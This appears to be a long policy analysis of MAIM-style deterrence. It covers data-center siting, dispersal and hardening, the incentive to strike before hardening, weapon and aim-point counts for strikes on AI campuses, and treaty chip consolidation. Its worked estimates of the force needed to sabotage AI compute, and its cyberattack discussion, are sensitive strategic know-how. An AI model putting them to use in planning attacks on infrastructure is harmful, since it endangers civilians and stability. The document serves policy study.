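Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) suggest in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine how much danger civilians face in a war. Putting a data center in a remote place means fewer people live close enough to be harmed by a strike, or by the smoke and leaking fuel that follow, but it does less to protect patients in a hospital 500 kilometers away that depends on the center's computers.

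Separating different kinds of work would help more. The law already requires governments to take feasible steps to protect their civilians from the effects of attacks. Just Security sets out three options for military computing:

1. The armed forces can avoid commercial data centers entirely. South Korea has a separate center for its military documents, and North Korean attacks on it in 2017 didn't affect civilian services.
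2. They can rent commercial computers in separate buildings or self-contained modules, which Amazon already supplies to the Pentagon.
3. If they have to share a building, they can choose one without critical civilian data such as health or banking records.

Moffet and Travers think governments have a duty to physically separate military and civilian computing. UNIDIR leaves open whether the law requires this. Full separation would be expensive because commercial clouds keep prices down partly by sharing machines among many customers, and because militaries want the newest AI chips, which those clouds have.

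The same approach could work for frontier AI. A company could train its models on campuses with their own power connections and keep payment systems and hospital databases somewhere else. Companies building new American campuses are already moving in this direction for commercial reasons. If a campus had no outside customers, an attack on it would stop fewer essential services, and its owner would find it harder to claim that the site was too important to civilians to attack.

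But this separation is hard to maintain. A developer with idle chips has a strong reason to rent them out or use them to serve customers. xAI used Colossus 1 to train its own models, but within about two years of opening it was renting it to Anthropic. An inspector could confirm that a campus held no hospital records, but an attacker who relied on that report a year later might be wrong.

Moving AI services off the training campuses would also require more chips. Under the assumption in the previous section's model of attacks, a developer uses 37 percent of its compute to serve customers, so it would have to keep more than a third of its chips at other sites. An attacker could spare those sites only if it believed they would keep serving the public. A developer that had lost its training campuses would have a strong reason to use the remaining sites for training instead.

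## Whether dispersal and hardening defeat deterrence by sabotage

MAIM can restrain a government only if the government expects its rivals to be able to sabotage its AI project. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, argues that rivals will be able to, because AI projects are easier to attack than to defend. Critics reply that a determined government could spread, bury or hide its compute until sabotage no longer worked.

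### Why attacking might stay easier

A state could try to protect its AI project by building it deep underground, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) estimates takes three to five times as long as building on the surface. An ordinary data center takes one and a half to three years, so a buried one would take roughly 5 to 15 years. Tencent finished its whole Guizhou complex, including the tunnels, in under three years, so that estimate is probably too high for medium-sized sites, but nobody has tried to bury a gigawatt campus.

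Burying a site under rock also doesn't stop hackers or disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a rival could sabotage the site during construction, or threaten something unrelated to AI until the builder gave up.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to use cyberattacks, which are cheaper, well before missiles, and they describe security at most AI companies as "remarkably lax". They also argue that powerful states could cut off the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. They think protecting a project against all these dangers would take so much time and effort that the project would fall behind its competitors.

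Dispersal may not help much against hackers either. Sites that train one model together have to exchange data, and they often run the same software, so a single piece of malicious code might reach all of them.

The case for missiles has weakened since Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025, because half of the tracked American capacity was spread over eight sites then and 13 a year later.

MAIM's supporters want governments to leave AI projects vulnerable on purpose. Building data centers in remote places helps because an attack there would do less harm to everyone else, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise against any hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for artificial superintelligence (ASI) should favor remote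 data centers. They should also oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival that can watch and hack a project has less need to bomb it. He argues that those who prefer the race should want the United States to harden data centers in advance, invest in distributed training and commit itself to severe retaliation.

### Whether the losses would stop a project

Critics doubt that sabotage can do more than slow a project down. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a country can rebuild destroyed data centers and move training to other sites, and that a well-motivated military project could go underground.

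MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, makes a similar argument about cyberattacks. Even Stuxnet, the best-known attack of this kind, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Different companies operate different types of AI chips, so code that ruins one cluster may not work on the next. Operators who noticed the damage could also switch off the power before it spread. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but espionage, cyberattacks and missile strikes never halted AI development. He acknowledges that this is a small sample.

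Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, doubts that physical attacks could do it either. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The argument is stronger about China's ability to strike than about that of the United States, which has far more conventional weapons that could reach its rival's sites.

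Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. A state that fears sabotage has to divert resources from research to protection. If it hardens its sites and refuses to negotiate, its rivals learn that its intentions are hostile and can justify stronger measures.

Hardening does take resources, but burial would add only about 17 percent to the cost of the hypothetical 500-megawatt campus, and concrete about 6 percent. The lost time would probably hurt a developer more than the added expense. Delaney raises the same objection to the idea that the United States could simply defend itself, because the time spent on defenses might let China catch up.

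Hardening is also a poor sign of hostile intent. The United Arab Emirates is redesigning its largest AI project because Iran attacked data centers there, and few people would see that as a bid for world dominance. An American company might bury a data center after a drone scare or because its insurer demanded it. Dispersal is even harder to interpret, because cheap electricity and a shortage of grid connections can explain it.

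### Hidden projects and unclear red lines

An attacker has to find a project before sabotaging it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that mutual threats of sabotage are stable only if each side has enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to disrupt them. Dispersal and hardening reduce that ability, and concealment reduces visibility.

Jason Ross Arnold's commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race, since rivals would be just as suspicious without MAIM. They hope the threat of sabotage will lead states to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't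 see, and it needs the inspections to see it.

Large sites are difficult to hide even in unusual places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly do a training run on 100,000 H100e under the sea. Power and cooling would be manageable, but connecting the chips and repairing them by hand would be so difficult that only a rich state willing to accept high costs and long delays could do it. The paper considers a cheating state more likely to use underground sites or ones disguised as ordinary industry.

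The more serious problem may be chips that a government already has. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that states might stockpile chips before a ban or keep them at military sites closed to inspectors. Most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centers, but even if that remains true, the chips elsewhere could eventually be enough for a large secret training run. Barnett considers hidden stockpiles easier to reverse than chips spread among many owners, because a government that changes its mind can open its own sites.

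Critics also object that MAIM has no clear red line. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and a state can keep each step too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. The United States has hinted that it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating the attack would have to be. Abecassis worries that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months to years.

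Dispersal makes an early red line more important, because an attack on fifty sites takes longer to prepare than an attack on five. Abecassis recommends drawing the line at advanced chip production or the concentration of compute, which are both easier to monitor than research. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggests that a state could threaten to sabotage any attempt to build a large underground data center. A rival could see that line being crossed, because the builders would have to remove millions of tonnes of rock. Dispersal is harder to draw a line against, because no single 100-megawatt building makes a country much harder to attack. A rival would struggle to justify bombing the fortieth building after ignoring the first thirty-nine.

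### Why hardening means something different for nuclear weapons

During the Cold War, both superpowers put missiles in concrete silos and hid them in submarines. This made a surprise attack pointless, because enough weapons would survive to destroy the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks this assurance, because nobody knows whether sabotage would succeed, whereas nuclear retaliation almost certainly would have. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong standard, because MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation.

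Mazarr considers that difference the main problem. The nuclear balance was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to remain able to gain that way. He would instead have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and have the United States disperse, conceal and harden its own so that an attack would achieve little. In another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

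The Cold War comparison gives only limited support for hardening. A missile in a silo was dangerous only if launched, and its owner had strong reasons not to launch it. A protected AI project keeps improving, so if the rival fears what the project will produce, protecting it makes the rival less safe.

The disagreement about hardening therefore depends on how suddenly AI could give one country an overwhelming advantage. Mazarr expects progress to come in many steps and to be uneven across fields, so no single step would let one side dominate. In that case a rival can let a hardened project continue and try to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a small lead into total dominance. They warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. If they are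 right, successful hardening could cause such a war.

### The incentive to strike before hardening is finished

Hardening a large campus takes years, and a rival can watch it happen. A government that might later want to stop the project therefore has to consider attacking while it still can.

A simple model shows when an early attack would look worthwhile. Suppose a strike now would have an 80 percent chance of stopping the project, but a strike after hardening would have only a 20 percent chance. Let *p* be the chance that the project ever becomes dangerous, *B* the harm it would then do to the rival, and *C* the cost of the war that a strike would cause. The rival's expected losses are:

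- Strike now: C + 0.2pB
- Wait, and strike only if the project becomes dangerous: p(C + 0.8B)
- Never strike: pB

Striking now is the best choice for the rival when the cost of war is below these limits:

| Chance that the project becomes dangerous | Highest cost of war at which striking now is best |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7% of the harm from the project |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 72% |

In this model, the only reason to strike early is that the project might be hardened later. Otherwise, waiting would always be better, because a later strike would work just as well and might turn out to be unnecessary.

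The model assumes that a successful strike ends the danger for good. If it only delayed the danger by a few years, the limits would be lower. War with a nuclear-armed country could also do at least as much harm as it was meant to prevent. Most governments would therefore probably wait unless they were nearly certain about both the danger and the hardening. But a government that believed its survival was at stake might accept a very destructive war. Rendall and colleagues also note that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis.

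The state that fears an attack has the opposite incentive, which is to start hardening as early as possible, while its AI is still too weak to alarm anyone and its rival has the least evidence. It could start with measures that look ordinary, such as wider spacing between buildings or backup sites in other regions. Public discussion of bombing data centers encourages early hardening. If the state succeeds, its rival may find that by the time the danger is clear, it is too late to attack effectively. A rival that foresees this might threaten to attack earlier, which gives the state another reason to hurry.

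The rival would have options short of war. It could damage the unfinished underground site by cyberattack or through a bribed contractor, or it could strike only the construction site. That site is a much smaller target than thirty working campuses, and destroying it wouldn't interrupt anyone's payments. But the existing data centers would keep running, and an attack on the mainland of a nuclear power would still be extremely dangerous.

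Better cybersecurity creates a similar problem without any construction. Companies want it to keep competitors and criminals from stealing their models. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable. States would first lose the steps of the ladder that MAIM's proponents most want them to use.

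A government can also protect its data centers by threatening to retaliate. MAIM's defender in the comments calls this "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilizing. The threat requires no construction, so a rival has no unfinished project to attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States prepare responses to attacks on its AI infrastructure, keep the detailed plans mostly secret, and issue a vaguer public warning. The responses it mentions, such as economic sanctions, are fairly mild and might not deter a rival that expected to lose everything.

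### Stopping a project or making it too costly

A threat of sabotage can discourage a project through deterrence by denial, which means convincing the other side that the project will fail, or deterrence by punishment, which means convincing it that the project will do it more harm than good even if the project succeeds. For denial, the attacker must be able to destroy enough to stop the project, or at least to delay it for as long as the attacker needs. Punishment may take much less destruction, because the attacker only has to be able to cause enough harm.

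Suppose a project has 5 gigawatts of IT power, divided equally among its sites, and can continue with a fifth of that. At Epoch AI's estimate of $19 billion for 500 megawatts, the sites cost $190 billion in all. The next table compares the number an attacker would have to destroy for each purpose:

| Sites in the project | Sites to destroy to stop it | Sites to destroy to cause a $30 billion loss |
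|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 2 |
| 20 | 17 | 4 |
| 50 | 41 | 8 |

Spreading the project over 50 sites instead of 10 raises the number of sites an attacker must hit to stop it by 32, to 41, but the number it must hit to cause a $30 billion loss rises by only 6, to 8. An attack on eight sites would still be serious, but it is much more feasible than an attack on 41. A partial success also counts toward punishment, since an attacker that hit only six of eight planned sites would still cause a loss of $23 billion, whereas an attack that left ten of the 50 sites working would fail to stop the project.

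A rival could also threaten targets other than data centers, such as ports, refineries or warships, which dispersing chips does not protect. Delaney mentions a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics across a continent. Dispersal would hardly reduce that threat, but such an explosion would also be a nuclear attack on the whole country.

Dispersal therefore pushes a rival from denial toward threats of punishment. MIRI's essay argues that this is worse, because such threats are usually less stable and more likely to escalate. It also questions whether they would work, since a government that expects superintelligence to bring permanent security, or to save it from domination, might accept very large losses. Amazon alone planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, so losing $30 billion worth of data centers would probably not stop a national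 project.

Denial has a weakness even against a concentrated project. Iskander Rehman, Mazarr and Karl Mueller of RAND argued in 2025 that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it destroyed, so it might as well try in case the attack never comes or fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals can increase the penalties step by step and tie their threats to the riskiest methods, so that a state which won't stop at least chooses safer ones. Abecassis allows that cautious leaders might give up if they were almost certain to lose the whole investment. But dispersal makes that loss much less certain.

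Private companies may be easier to discourage than governments, as Amazon's slow return to the Gulf suggests. Dispersal would do little to reassure investors, since each would wonder whether its own site would be attacked next.

### What would settle the dispute

Whether hardening defeats sabotage depends partly on how fast hardened capacity grows relative to total capacity and to the amount a dangerous project needs. Suppose a country has 12 gigawatts of AI capacity, doubles the total every year and puts 1 gigawatt a year underground. After three years it has 96 gigawatts, with only about 3 percent underground. If staying ahead takes a large share of all compute, an attacker could still ruin the project by destroying the capacity above ground.

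But 3 gigawatts is more than twice the IT power of Colossus 2. If that is enough to build a dangerous AI, it hardly matters that the other 93 gigawatts are exposed. Better software would lower the amount needed. Barnett cites estimates that the compute required for a given level of AI falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. Even at threefold, the buried 3 gigawatts could do as much after three years as 81 gigawatts running today's methods:

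3 gigawatts × 3^3 = 81 gigawatts

MAIM's supporters therefore have the stronger case if progress depends on having the most chips, and its critics do if progress depends mainly on better methods.

Larger tests of distributed training would also help. If a company trains a leading model at twenty distant sites with little loss, dispersal will protect pretraining in addition to the work that is already easy to spread. If such runs keep failing above a certain size, a few large campuses will remain worth attacking. Companies may run these tests for commercial reasons.

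No public case shows whether a cyberattack can ruin large numbers of AI chips or only interrupt a training run that later resumes from saved progress. Governments that know are likely to keep it secret, because revealing a method lets the other side defend against it. As long as each side is unsure what the other can do, the threat of a cyberattack may discourage some projects even if the attack would fail.

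Delaney has put rough probabilities on the whole argument. They are 70 percent that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, 60 percent that it will then carry out sabotage that costs the United States at least six months, and 60 percent that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25 percent. If hardening and dispersal halved the chance that the United States would back down, the result would fall to about 13 percent:

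0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 13 percent

It would fall further if China saw the hardening and decided that sabotage was no longer worth trying.

The first of these probabilities doesn't depend on dispersal or hardening. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. As long as Chinese leaders see it that way, they have little reason to threaten even exposed American data centers.

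## When a strike stops looking like limited enforcement

The target government has to see a limited enforcement strike as limited. The closest precedents are attacks on suspected weapons programs in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons. The last three rows of the table are worked examples of strikes on AI compute, with ten aim points per site and three weapons per aim point.

| Attack | Targets | Weapons | Duration | Stated aim |
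|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | 1 reactor | 16 bombs | 80 seconds | Stop Iraq from making atomic bombs |
| Iraq, December 1998 | 100, with 275 aim points | About 415 cruise missiles, plus bombs | 70 hours | Weaken Iraq's weapons programs and its threat to neighbors |
| Syria, 2007 | 1 reactor | 17–24 tons of bombs | 13 minutes | None until 2018 |
| Iran, June 2025 | 3 sites | About 75 | 25 minutes | Stop Iran's nuclear program |
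| Iran, first day of the 2026 war | Over 1,000 | Not published | 24 hours | Destroy missiles and navy, prevent nuclear weapons |
| One AI campus | 1 site, 10 aim points | 30 | One salvo | Stop one AI project |
| 30 AI sites | 300 aim points | 900 | One salvo or more | Disable most frontier compute |
| 96 AI sites | 960 aim points | 2,880 | Probably days | The same, including smaller sites |

An attack on one campus would be about the size of the raids on single reactors. An attack on 30 sites would have slightly more aim points than the 1998 bombing of Iraq and use twelve times as many weapons as the June 2025 attack on Iran. An attack on 96 sites would have close to as many aim points as there are targets on the first day of a war.

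### Stated aims and actual targets

Israel's attack on Osirak was narrow in almost every way. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* (2012), planners calculated that eight direct hits would destroy the reactor and that 16 well-aimed bombs would give a 99 percent chance of success. Fourteen bombs hit, and a smaller reactor and a laboratory in the same complex were undamaged. Two days after the attack, the Israeli government's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981) explained that Israel had struck before the reactor started up because bombing it later would have spread fallout over Baghdad. The government also said it had chosen a Sunday to spare foreign staff and that none were hurt, but the magazine reports that one French technician died.

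In 2007 Israel limited the danger by keeping quiet about its raid on Syria's reactor. Heller (2018), in *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007*, reports that the briefing before the raid included an instruction not to attribute it to Israel, to reduce the chance of all-out war. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert told President Bush that publicity might force Syria to retaliate. Syria could play down the loss of one building in the desert, but a country couldn't play down the loss of 30 data centers, because their customers would notice within minutes. An attacker acting under MIRI's draft treaty couldn't keep quiet either, because the treaty requires it to publish its purpose.

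The 1998 attack on Iraq, Operation Desert Fox, is one of the precedents that MIRI's researchers cite for limited force. But only 12 of its 100 planned targets belonged to the industry behind Iraq's suspected weapons of mass destruction, according to Zenko, in *Is Operation Desert Fox a Useful Comparison for Bombing Iran?* Another 34 were air defense sites and 20 were command posts. The rest included barracks, airfields and a refinery. Zenko concludes that the operation was mainly meant to punish Saddam Hussein's government. The month before, President Clinton had said that the United States wanted regime change in Iraq, so Iraqi leaders had good reason to doubt the narrower aims announced for the bombing.

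The June 2025 attack on Iran was closer to the treaty's idea of enforcement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said it was not about regime change and did not target Iranian troops or civilians (Olay, *Hegseth, Caine Laud Success of U.S. Strike on Iran Nuke Sites*). Eight months later, Hegseth also described the aims of a much larger attack as narrow. *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* (Lopez, 2026) lists command centers, air defenses, missile sites and airfields among the first targets, and reports that the campaign killed Iran's supreme leader. An Iranian officer could hardly have inferred the announced limits from the first day's events.

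### Why a large attack is harder to interpret

A large force is hard to assemble in secret. Before the 2026 war, the United States spent 30 days moving two aircraft carriers, hundreds of fighters and thousands of troops toward Iran. In June 2025, by contrast, seven bombers flew from the United States while decoys headed the other way over the Pacific, and Iran apparently did not detect the bombers. If the United States gathered enough ships to fire 900 Tomahawks, Chinese leaders would see them and have weeks to consider their purpose. They would probably think a war over Taiwan more likely than an attack on data centers.

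The attacker may also have to hit air defenses first. Clinton told Israel's prime minister during Desert Fox that these and Iraq's communications were the first things American forces tried to destroy. At the Iraqi ratio of 34 air defense targets to 12 weapons-industry targets, a strike on 30 AI sites would include 85 air defense targets:

30 × (34 ÷ 12) = 85

That is probably too many, since Desert Fox had other aims and long-range missiles can avoid some defenses. But a wider war would begin the same way, so even ten such targets would make the purpose harder to recognize. The problem is smaller for an attack on the American interior, where there is little missile defense to suppress.

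The defending government starts with some odds that an attack is limited, then changes them according to how well each explanation fits what it sees:

odds afterward = odds beforehand × (chance of this pattern if the attack is limited ÷ chance of this pattern if a wider war is starting)

The next table assumes that a limited attack of each size would certainly produce the pattern in the first column. The chances in the second column are guesses.

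| What the defender sees in the first hour | Chance that a wider war would start this way | Belief that the attack is limited, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles heading for one remote campus | 5% | 95% | 69% |
| Missiles heading for 30 sites | 30% | 77% | 27% |
| The same, after attacks on air defenses and command posts | 90% | 53% | 11% |

In the last row, the defender learns almost nothing from the attack, so its opinion barely changes. That opinion would improve later if the strikes kept hitting only data centers, but the defender might have to make important decisions before then.

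Attackers also have military reasons to confuse the other side. American cyber and space forces disrupted Iran's communications before the first bombs fell in 2026, and General Dan Caine said the opening attacks were "designed to daze and confuse them". But an attacker that wants the other government to understand the limits of a strike needs that government to be able to receive messages and assess the damage.

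### Schelling and the lines both sides can see

The American economist and deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling argued in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence* that enemies can limit a war without a formal agreement, but only if the limits are simple and conspicuous. Each side must show its proposed limit through its actions. In the extracts published in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he explains that "no gas" was a workable rule in the Second World War, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much and where. The same applies to nuclear weapons, because a side that accepts the use of ten has no obvious reason to object to an eleventh.

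*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes an experiment that illustrates the idea. Each pair of players had to divide a map without communicating, and their troops would clash unless both drew the same line. Most players drew the line along the map's only river. The 15 who ignored the river drew 14 different lines.

The border of a great power is a line of this kind. Schelling wrote that "limited war" had usually meant one that left the American and Soviet homelands untouched. A single missile fired at a data center in the United States or China would cross that line. "Only AI data centers" might then be a usable limit because it separates targets by kind, but it would be hard to recognize if the same buildings also did computing for banks and government offices. "No more than ten sites" would be a poor limit because ten is no more natural a stopping point than eleven. The top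 two levels of the MAIM escalation ladder have the same weakness.

By this reasoning, the first weapon may matter more than the next hundred. If so, the strongest case for a very small strike is that one campus is easy to identify as the whole target, though the defender still can't rule out a second attack.

### Conventional attacks that touch nuclear forces

Large strikes are also more likely to damage something that a country needs to control its nuclear weapons. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, studies "entanglement", in which nuclear and conventional forces rely on the same radars, satellites and communication links. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton 2019) explains that an attacker might strike these systems only to win a conventional battle and still weaken the other side's nuclear command. The victim could then mistakenly think the attacker was preparing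 to strike its nuclear forces. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) calls this mistake "misinterpreted warning".

An attacker on AI compute would have no wish to hit such systems, but it might need to disable radars and communications on the way to its targets. Suppose 3 percent of those supporting targets also served nuclear forces. With five supporting targets, the chance of hitting at least one of these would be 14 percent. With 85, it would be 92 percent:

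1 − 0.97^85 ≈ 92%

The type of weapon gives only limited reassurance. The American B-2 bomber and some Chinese missiles can carry nuclear or conventional weapons. Acton's *Is It a Nuke?* finds that governments have often misidentified weapons or been unsure about them before launch. The victim of a cyber operation may also think that software meant only for spying is a weapon.

The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* disagrees, pointing out that countries have attacked systems with both nuclear and conventional roles without starting a nuclear war, as when Ukraine attacked Russian strategic bombers with drones in 2025. But Russia could be confident that Ukraine was not about to launch a nuclear first strike. China couldn't rule that out as easily if the United States attacked. Acton doubts that the United States could destroy China's ability to retaliate, but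 notes that Washington openly plans for operations to limit the damage from a nuclear war.

### Signals besides size

The Korean War is good evidence that a large attack can remain limited if its boundaries are clear enough. The fighting was as intense as in the world wars, yet the United States did not bomb across the Yalu River into China, and its enemies did not attack American bases in Japan. Both sides could see these geographical limits, but they had months to learn them.

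Relations before the attack also matter. In the example above, an attack on 30 sites is more likely to look limited to a government that starts at 50 percent than an attack on a single campus is to one that starts at 10 percent. A treaty, a specific public warning or an offer of inspections could raise that starting figure. Israel publicly warned about Osirak in July 1980, almost a year before the raid.

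Public statements are easy to make, however, and a government may not keep to them. As American aircraft attacked North Vietnam in August 1964, President Johnson announced on television that the response was "limited and fitting" and that the United States wanted no wider war. Within a year the United States was bombing North Vietnam regularly. Avoiding casualties and sparing nearby targets are harder to fake, because the attacker has to give something up.

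The 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, is another precedent. On May 7, India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir that it described as terrorist camps, and said it had avoided military targets. Within four days, the two countries were attacking each other's air bases. The conflict stayed limited because a ceasefire followed, but India's original limit on targets did not last. An AI campus would also be far more valuable to its country than a militant camp.

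### Acting early

The simplest way to reduce the number of weapons needed is to attack before the target has spread across more sites. At 30 weapons per site, the number needed to disable half of tracked American capacity rose from 240 in September 2025 to 390 a year later. For 90 percent of capacity, it rose from 570 to 1,260.

Sometimes very little force is enough if it comes early. In 1979 saboteurs in France destroyed two reactor cores before they could be shipped to Iraq, which delayed the project by six months. Blocking a shipment of AI chips would require even less force.

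But an early attacker has less evidence that the danger is real. Israel could point to a date when the reactor would start, after which bombing it would endanger Baghdad. AI development has no equally visible deadline. The target country also has more time to recover and learn from the attack. Iraq went on to pursue uranium enrichment in secret at several sites, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

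### Hitting one site and making demands

An attacker could destroy one campus and offer to stop there if the other government paused a particular project or admitted inspectors. In the worked example, such a strike might take 30 weapons, less than half the number the United States used on Iran in June 2025. The threat of further strikes would put pressure on the government, so the first strike wouldn't need to disable the country's AI.

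This depends on having someone to negotiate with. Schelling recounts that in 1847 the American general Winfield Scott stopped outside Mexico City partly because an advance might have scattered the officials who could make peace. Attacks on leaders and their communications would make a deal over AI harder to reach, even if they made the raid easier.

The attacker would also leave most of the compute running. The largest American site held 8 percent of tracked national capacity in September 2026, so its loss might mean little to a determined government. If that government refused the demands, the attacker would have to give up or carry out the larger strike it had hoped to avoid, without the advantage of surprise.

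A strike meant to force a country to accept monitoring could also leave the attacker knowing less than before. In Desert Fox, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq after it obstructed UN weapons inspectors, and the inspectors never returned under that program. Zenko cites a Senate report that the CIA had no sources of its own on Iraq's weapons programs after 1998. Iraq rebuilt several of the damaged facilities within 14 months.

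### Gathering chips under a treaty

A treaty could reduce the force needed by moving chips into a few declared, monitored sites, as Article V of MIRI's draft would. Suppose a country has 9 gigawatts of IT power at 30 sites, with 30 megawatts per aim point, and moves it all to five equal sites:

| Arrangement | Sites to attack | Aim points | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over 30 sites | 30 | 300 | 900 |
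| Gathered at five sites, all in breach | 5 | 300 | 900 |
| Gathered at five sites, one in breach | 1 | 60 | 180 |
| One site in breach, designed with ten aim points | 1 | 10 | 30 |

Moving the chips reduces the number of weapons needed only because inspectors can then identify the site that broke the rules, which lets an attacker leave the other four alone. The treaty could reduce the number further by capping the total number of chips or requiring sites that are easy to disable. Fewer sites would also mean fewer air defenses, and a government that had accepted the treaty would be more likely to recognize an attack on one declared site as enforcement.

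The main drawback is that anyone else could attack the chips more easily too. In their Modern War Institute article, Vogt and Kollars expect even terrorist groups to see data centers as prime targets. Each treaty partner would also have a list of the other's sites, so if one planned to cheat, it could destroy the other's five and keep its own.

Governments would therefore want to defend the sites, but strong defenses would again raise the force needed for enforcement. A compromise might allow guards and drone defenses but prohibit missile defenses and deep burial. This would leave the sites exposed to any third country with good missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest formal understandings against fortifying data centers, modeled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses.

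Gathering chips in one place would also help a government that decided to break the treaty. It could expel the inspectors, take over the site, and start a large training run without linking distant campuses. In this example, the site would have 1.8 gigawatts of power, more than any AI data center had in late 2026. The other side would need to notice quickly and be ready to act, which could mean keeping missiles within range for years.

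Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which would let the parties shut down AI projects without an attack. But each government would have to trust that the other could not disconnect its own switch or use the shared one as leverage in an unrelated dispute.
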